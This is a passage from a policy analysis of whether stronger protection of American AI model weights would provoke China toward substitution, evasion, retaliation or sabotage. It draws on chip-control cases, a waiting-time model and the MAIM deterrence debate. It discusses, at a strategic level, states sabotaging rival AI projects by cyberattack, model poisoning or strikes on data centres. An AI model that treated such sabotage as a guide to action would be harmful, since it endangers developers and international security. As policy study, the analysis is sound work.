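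A single confirmed case of sabotage in the eight rounds would change the result considerably, putting the limit at 47 per cent. On the present evidence, it would be a mistake to count Volt Typhoon's newer network as sabotage in response to the October 2023 package, because nobody has reported that the group used the network to cause damage, and the crackdown explains its timing better.

More rounds would not settle the question soon, because even if every act became known, it would take 29 independent rounds without sabotage to bring the limit below 10 per cent, and the United States has had eight in four years. Evidence about intentions, such as intercepted orders or a clear account of what Chinese hackers do when they gain access to an AI developer, could be much more informative than the count.

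## Comparing the cases and applying them to model weights

Chinese companies looked for ways around nearly every American restriction, while the Chinese government retaliated only some of the time. Better protection for model weights would take no product off the Chinese market and need not involve any government measure, so the chip cases give little reason to expect retaliation. They are a poorer guide to whether Beijing would resort to sabotage, because it showed no sign of fearing a permanent defeat in any of them.

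| Technology denied | Public government measure? | Substitution | Evasion | Retaliation | Known sabotage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced AI chips, 2022 and 2023 | Yes | Faster growth of an existing industry | Smuggling and renting abroad | Micron review after 175 days; graphite licences after 3 | None |
| Memory and chipmaking tools, December 2024 | Yes | Quick for simpler tools, slow for memory | Smuggled memory | Ban on three metals after 1 day | None |
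| Weights of closed models, January 2025 | Yes, but never enforced | None visible | None visible | Protest only | None |
| Nvidia's H20, April to July 2025 | Yes | Beijing later steered buyers to Chinese chips | Surge in smuggling | None linked to it | None |
| US goods for affiliates of listed firms, September 2025 | Yes | Rule suspended too soon to tell | Rule suspended too soon to tell | Rare-earth rules with worldwide reach after 10 days | None |
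| Claude services, September 2025 | No, Anthropic's decision | Already under way | False accounts and distillation | None known | None |
| Mythos, from April 2026 | Only for 18 days in June | Calls for a Chinese equivalent | None known | None known | None |
| Rented chips abroad, November 2026 | Yes | Too early to tell | Too early to tell | Threatened, but none by day 9 | None |

### How regular, fast and reversible the responses were

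Evasion was usually the fastest response. Smuggling surged within three months of the H20 restriction, and MiniMax began collecting answers from a new Claude model within a day of its release. Evasion also seems the easiest response to reverse, since grey-market demand appeared to fall once the H20 was legal again. But evasion depended on other people being able to buy the technology. Smugglers diverted chips on their way to lawful customers, and distillers hid among millions of ordinary users. Nobody has reported a similar leak of Mythos, which only about 200 firms could use.

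Substitution was also common, but it was much slower, and most of it was under way before the denial. Studies of Chinese firms show that losing a foreign supply can raise research spending, though for the chip packages nobody has separated that effect from the effect of Beijing's older industrial policy. Substitution has also been hard to undo. For example, Beijing let in far fewer H200s than Chinese companies asked for.

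Of China's responses, retaliation varied most. Chinese penalties followed four of the eight US government measures in the table, which counts the 2022 and 2023 packages separately and includes the June 2026 directive on Mythos and Fable. Only the mineral ban of December 2024 and the rare-earth rules of October 2025 are clearly linked to the US measures they followed. Beijing also acted much faster once it had completed its legal system for export controls.

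Whether Beijing retaliated depended on what else it stood to gain or lose. In November 2026, it held back because a penalty would have endangered the truce. It has been willing to suspend penalties only in exchange for American concessions, and its officials kept their discretion over individual licences.

China is not known to have penalized Anthropic for either of its own decisions, to close its services to Chinese-controlled companies and to withhold Mythos. Two cases are weak evidence, and Anthropic had little left for Beijing to take away after giving up its Chinese customers. The other leading American developers also do almost no business in China, so Beijing would probably have to hurt other American industries to punish any of these companies for guarding their weights.

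### What better security would take away

Chinese toolmakers gained customers because the chip controls took American products off the market. Better security for the weights of closed models would take no product away from lawful customers, because American developers have never sold those weights. The only people who would lose anything are those planning to steal a copy.

Better security also gives Beijing no public event to respond to, because a developer can move its weights to offline computers, or let fewer employees copy them, without telling anyone. If the commerce ministry did find out, objecting would imply that China steals American models, which Beijing denies.

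The measures would become public if the US government required them. Lohn suggests that the cybersecurity agency CISA might be able to order developers to adopt some defences, as another agency did for pipelines and railways. He also wants Congress to ask developers for proof that they can protect their technology before helping them with energy, finance or lighter regulation. These rules would still bind only American companies, but they would resemble the chip controls much more if they came with sanctions on Chinese firms. Beijing has already threatened countermeasures if Washington uses distillation as a pretext to suppress Chinese firms. A ban on employing Chinese nationals in AI laboratories would also be visible and easy to resent.

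The supply of chips limits how far China could respond by building more models of its own. If Chinese developers wanted to train bigger models because they could no longer steal American ones, they would need more chips, and they already use nearly all they can get. They could move some chips from serving customers to training, but that would hurt their business.

But the shortage of chips also makes theft more attractive, because a thief gets a leading model without the huge amount of computing power needed to train it. Running a stolen model for millions of users would still take many chips, but running it for one intelligence agency would take far fewer.

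### What a stolen copy is worth

A hacker needs to copy a model only once, unlike a smuggler, who has to move every chip. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney think China could very likely steal a leading American model if it wanted to, and that doing so could keep it competitive even if its own industry fell behind. If Chinese leaders are counting on being able to steal models, better security would deny them something valuable, even though nobody offered it to them.

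How valuable it is depends on what else they could do. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, models the time until an adversary gets an adequate substitute for a withheld model. There are several routes, including theft, distillation, the adversary's own research and another developer's release, and each has a rate per year. If the routes are independent, the rates add up:

average wait in years = 1 / (rate of theft + rate of distillation + rate of own research + …)

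Commey assumes a total rate of 0.95 a year for sophisticated adversaries, which gives an average wait of about 1.05 years. If theft made up half of that rate, blocking it completely would raise the average wait to 2.1 years. The adversary would still eventually succeed through the other routes.

The gap between Chinese and American models suggests a smaller effect. Raschka puts it at about three months for public models. None of the prosecuted thefts of AI secrets involved a leading model's weights, so other routes may be enough to keep the gap that small. An average wait of three months corresponds to a rate of four successes a year. If theft alone would take a year on average, adding it would raise the rate to five a year and shorten the wait to 2.4 months, so blocking it would delay China by about 18 days. Even if Chinese hackers could steal every new model on the day it was finished,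 blocking them would delay China by only the three months that the other routes take.

This estimate has two weaknesses. It leaves out the stronger models that American companies have not released, for which the gap may be much wider and a stolen copy worth much more. The routes are also not fully independent. Distillation, domestic training and running a stolen model all require chips, so a worse chip shortage would slow all three.

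Commey's model also shows how denial can cause substitution. The adversary can spend effort to speed up its search, and extra effort is worth more when the other ways of getting the AI model are slow. If theft becomes impossible, the adversary therefore works harder on what remains. The equation for its best level of effort implies that this extra work never fully makes up for the lost route. It is reasonable to expect better security to prompt some additional Chinese effort, but China would still end up further behind than if it could steal.

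### The theory of mutual sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, makes the most developed argument that a large AI lead would provoke an attack. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Wang founded the data company Scale AI. They describe a dynamic called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, which they think may soon exist between major powers. The dynamic concerns superintelligence, meaning AI that is far better than people at nearly all mental tasks.

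Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) set out the reasoning in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to critics. A country that alone had superintelligence could develop new weapons much faster than anyone else, and might even find a way to defeat its rivals' nuclear forces. Its rivals could not rely on a promise never to do so. They could stop it from building superintelligence, because the data centres are too large and too hot to hide easily, security at most laboratories is "remarkably lax", and few suppliers can make the chips. Rivals would therefore threaten to sabotage any project that seemed close to giving one country such power, and carry out the threat if necessary. If every country expects this, none has much reason to attempt such a project.

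*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) describes how sabotage could escalate from cyberattacks to poisoning a rival's models and, in extreme cases, destroying data centres or chip supply chains. It cites three precedents, all involving nuclear programmes: Allied sabotage in Nazi Germany, American and Israeli cyberattacks on Iran, and American cyber sabotage in North Korea. In each case the saboteurs were already at war with the target or far stronger than it. China would be attacking the strongest military power in the world in peacetime, so these precedents are better evidence that Chinese sabotage is feasible than that it is likely.

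The theory works only if the rival can see the dangerous project in time and damage it. The rival must also believe that the other country will soon gain overwhelming power, and fear that outcome more than the consequences of an attack. Hendrycks and Khoja's main example of a project that would meet these conditions is an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research without human help and each generation designs a better one. They expect a recursion to take months or years to produce superintelligence, which would leave rivals time to act.

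*Superintelligence Strategy* includes stealing weights among the steps that a worried state could take. A reader defending this theory in a comment on Wildeford and Delaney's article calls such theft "arguably a type of maiming attack", because it narrows the gap between the two countries. Theft and sabotage can thus both reduce a rival's lead, and a state that can no longer steal is left with more destructive ways to do so.

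For this reason *Superintelligence Strategy* warns that security strong enough to keep out a superpower would increase the risk of escalation. Hendrycks and Khoja add that a country with a weak AI industry, such as Russia, might prefer to start a war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals' projects or stealing their best models. Similarly, *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that if AI projects became very resistant to cyberattacks and covert sabotage, a threat to stop them would have to rely on missiles.

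This is the best argument that protecting weights could lead to violence, but it applies less to China than to Russia. China has a strong AI industry whose public models are only months behind US models. Protecting weights would remove one of China's ways of keeping up but leave it several others.

### Denial without a lead, and a lead without denial

According to the theory, a country would resort to sabotage if it thought it could not survive a rival's lead. Denial alone would not provoke it. Suppose an American company put excellent security around a model no better than DeepSeek's latest. China would have no reason to attack, because the model would give the United States no advantage. Suppose another company let anyone download its current model while its AI systems designed successors faster than any rival could match. The theory predicts that China would try to stop that company, even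 though it was denying China very little.

Weight security matters to the theory only because it could make the lead last longer and make it harder for outsiders to judge. Spies who can copy a model can also find out how good it is, and a government that loses this source of information may assume the worst. Sarah Kreps, in her chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), argues that such uncertainty is the main danger in the period before artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches people across a broad range of tasks. Governments that don't know what their rivals have are more likely to miscalculate.

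Published test results or supervised trials could reduce this uncertainty without making the weights easier to steal. Some defences against theft have no effect on sabotage. For example, encrypting the weights does not protect a data centre's power supply. But disconnecting computers from the internet protects against both theft and many cyberattacks, so a rival that saw it happening might interpret it as preparation for a bid for dominance.

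### Disputes over the theory

Wildeford and Delaney argue that sabotage threats would not keep the peace the way nuclear weapons did. Everyone can recognise a nuclear attack and usually tell who launched it, but AI improves gradually and no single step clearly calls for a response. Sabotage might fail, or delay a project only until its owners rebuilt it. It could also provoke nuclear retaliation, since the 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review left open that response to a severe enough cyberattack. Chinese leaders might prefer the risk of American dominance to the risk of nuclear war.

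MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) raises a related difficulty. Outsiders must be able to detect some level of progress and stop a project there, before it goes too far. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* also doubts that states could see enough of one another's work. Hendrycks and Khoja accept that poor visibility makes conflict more likely but blame the race itself. They say that sabotage can work even if no one identifies the attacker, because it stops the project either way. They also say that vague limits can deter. No country has used a cyberattack to shut down the American power grid, for example, although Washington has never said exactly how it would respond.

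Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, thinks the threat is not credible because neither country could hit hundreds of AI targets in the other without using nuclear weapons. This objection applies more to a plan to stop the whole American industry than to an attack on one company's project. If a single developer were about to pull far ahead, disabling a few of its sites might prevent that for a time. But other American developers would still be working on similar systems and would now be on guard.

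Mazarr also expects superintelligence to arrive through many small steps and at different times in different fields, so that no country suddenly finds itself helpless. He says that, according to most reports on official Chinese thinking, officials do not see a decisive disadvantage approaching and instead see a gradual competition in which applying AI widely matters as much as having the best model. Mythos shows that a single model can alarm Chinese officials, but they feared it as a hacking tool, a much smaller threat than losing the ability to defend the country.

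James Fearon, another contributor to the volume by Kreps and colleagues, questions whether even a very large AI lead would be decisive. To disarm a nuclear power, an attacker would have to find and destroy almost all of its submarines and mobile missile launchers, without having tested the plan under real conditions. Even perfect missile defences would not stop a bomb smuggled into a port. If Fearon is right, China could lose the AI race and still deter an invasion, which makes a desperate attack on American data centres hard to justify.

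Governments could still act on the belief that Fearon is wrong. Karl Mueller, in the same volume, points to Japan in 1941, whose leaders started a disastrous war out of strategic desperation. The United States had cut off most of Japan's oil that summer, so denial contributed to the attack. But Japan lost a supply that its navy and army depended on, and faced a deadline as its reserves ran down. Better weight security would take no existing supply from China and impose no deadline unless Chinese leaders also believed that the American lead was about to become permanent.

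Most of these objections concern whether mutual threats would produce a stable peace, and they have less bearing on whether a frightened government would try sabotage anyway. An attack that comes too early, or that delays a rival by only a few weeks, still does damage and could start a war. The objections therefore weaken the case for relying on MAIM more than the fear of sabotage behind it.

Mueller gives a more direct reason to doubt that China would attack. China could let the Americans reach AGI first and follow quickly, hoping to put the technology to better use. It would then prioritize spying, and sabotage would be counterproductive because a damaged project yields nothing to steal. Chinese developers have used a similar strategy with American models so far. Much better weight security would make that strategy harder, but a follower can also learn from products, publications and employees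 who change jobs.

Experts also disagree about whether protecting AI projects would make an attack more or less likely. Hendrycks and Khoja advise against protection so heavy that rivals could see it as a drastic escalation. Mazarr wants the United States to conceal, disperse and harden its AI facilities so that nobody thinks a first strike would succeed. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also presents resilience as a way to deter conflict. Mueller's chapter observes that most protective measures add little to a country's ability to attack others, so they should worry a rival less than new weapons would. The effect of protection depends mainly on what the rival expects. Strong defences make an attack look pointless to a rival that expects AI to advance gradually, but they may persuade a rival that thinks it is about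 to lose everything to attack before they are finished.

### Whether secure weights encourage racing

Better security could also increase tension by giving both countries more reason to race. If China could quickly steal whatever the United States built, an American victory would benefit the United States less and hurt China less. Secure weights make the winner's lead last longer, which increases the difference between winning and losing for both countries.

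The same arithmetic as in Commey's model shows when this would matter. Suppose China would need three months on average either to match a new American model by its own efforts or to steal it. With both routes open, the American lead would last six weeks on average, and with theft blocked it would last three months. If China instead needed two years to match the model by its own efforts, blocking theft would extend the average lead from less than three months to two years. The argument about racing is therefore weak while Chinese developers are close behind, but would become strong if they fell far behind.

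One reply is that American developers have been racing for years despite poor security, so removing the risk of theft may not speed them up much. Their motives are largely commercial, and a stolen copy in China would lose them few customers because they hardly sell there. The US government might respond more strongly, since it cares about the lead over China for military reasons.

Poor security can also give developers a reason to hurry. A developer that expects China to copy its best model within weeks has no lead to use for extra safety tests, whereas one with secure weights could delay a release to run them. It might not, however. Miles Brundage, also in Kreps and colleagues' volume, warns that competition leads companies to neglect safety and security, and a company with rivals in the same city may feel that pressure however far behind China is.

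Security measures also slow a developer down when researchers cannot move files freely or need approval to use a model. Hendrycks and Khoja say that defending against every kind of attack would take a lot of time and make a developer much less competitive. A company that adopted such measures alone would fall behind its American competitors. Companies are therefore less likely to adopt them voluntarily, but it is also hard to describe strong security as a way of racing.

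An essay in Lawfare argues that AI capabilities will spread even faster than earlier weapons did, so a temporary lead is worth little. If so, securing weights would not raise the stakes much. But the essay bases this partly on how easily digital technology can be copied, and weight security would make copying harder. Better evidence for rapid spread is that Chinese developers have stayed close to the leaders without any known theft of leading models' weights.

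An agreement between governments could also reduce the incentive to race. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) models the race as a game and finds that cooperation against proliferation becomes possible once the players account for shared and accumulating dangers, such as misuse or AI that escapes control. Weight security would help such an agreement, because a promise to limit dangerous models means little if criminals can steal them. It could also make a slowdown easier to accept, since neither side would have to fear that the other was secretly training with a stolen copy.

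### How likely each response is

China will almost certainly keep building its own leading models, however well American developers protect theirs. Better security would probably do little to increase that effort (moderate confidence, perhaps 75 per cent), because Beijing's policy of self-reliance is much older than the dispute over AI models, Chinese developers already have a protected home market, and the chip shortage limits how much more they could train. The main reason for doubt is that Chinese laboratories may have relied on undiscovered thefts. If they have, losing that source would force them to do much more of the work themselves.

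Evasion would probably change form more than it would grow. Spies who could no longer copy weights would have more reason to steal training methods, which Lohn also lists as something China may want to steal. Chinese companies would have more reason to hire employees from American developers and to distil those developers' models. Developers that protect only their weights should expect these attempts.

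China is very unlikely to retaliate openly against quiet improvements in security, and about 95 per cent confidence in that seems justified. Beijing has retaliated against public measures by governments, usually ones that hurt Chinese companies, and security work at an American laboratory is neither public nor harmful to any lawful Chinese business. Confidence that China would not retaliate should be lower, perhaps 80 per cent, if Washington made the security compulsory and said that China was the reason. If the same announcement included sanctions on Chinese AI companies, the sanctions would probably provoke retaliation.

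Sabotage in response to better weight security also looks unlikely while Chinese models are only months behind, though this judgment warrants low to moderate confidence at most. It rests more on China's motives than on the eight rounds of denial without known sabotage, which are too few to rule out much. Sabotage would risk war with a nuclear power, might not delay the American industry for long, and would damage projects from which China hopes to learn.

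If Chinese leaders believed that an American project was about to give the United States lasting dominance, the risk of sabotage would be much higher, though the chip cases give no basis for estimating it. Securing the weights could then increase that risk by removing theft as a less violent alternative. But leaving the weights easy to steal would be an unreliable way to prevent conflict. China would still need the chips to run a stolen copy on the same scale, and the copy would soon be out of date if the Americans were improving their systems as fast as Beijing feared. Weak defences would also let criminals and other governments steal the weights.
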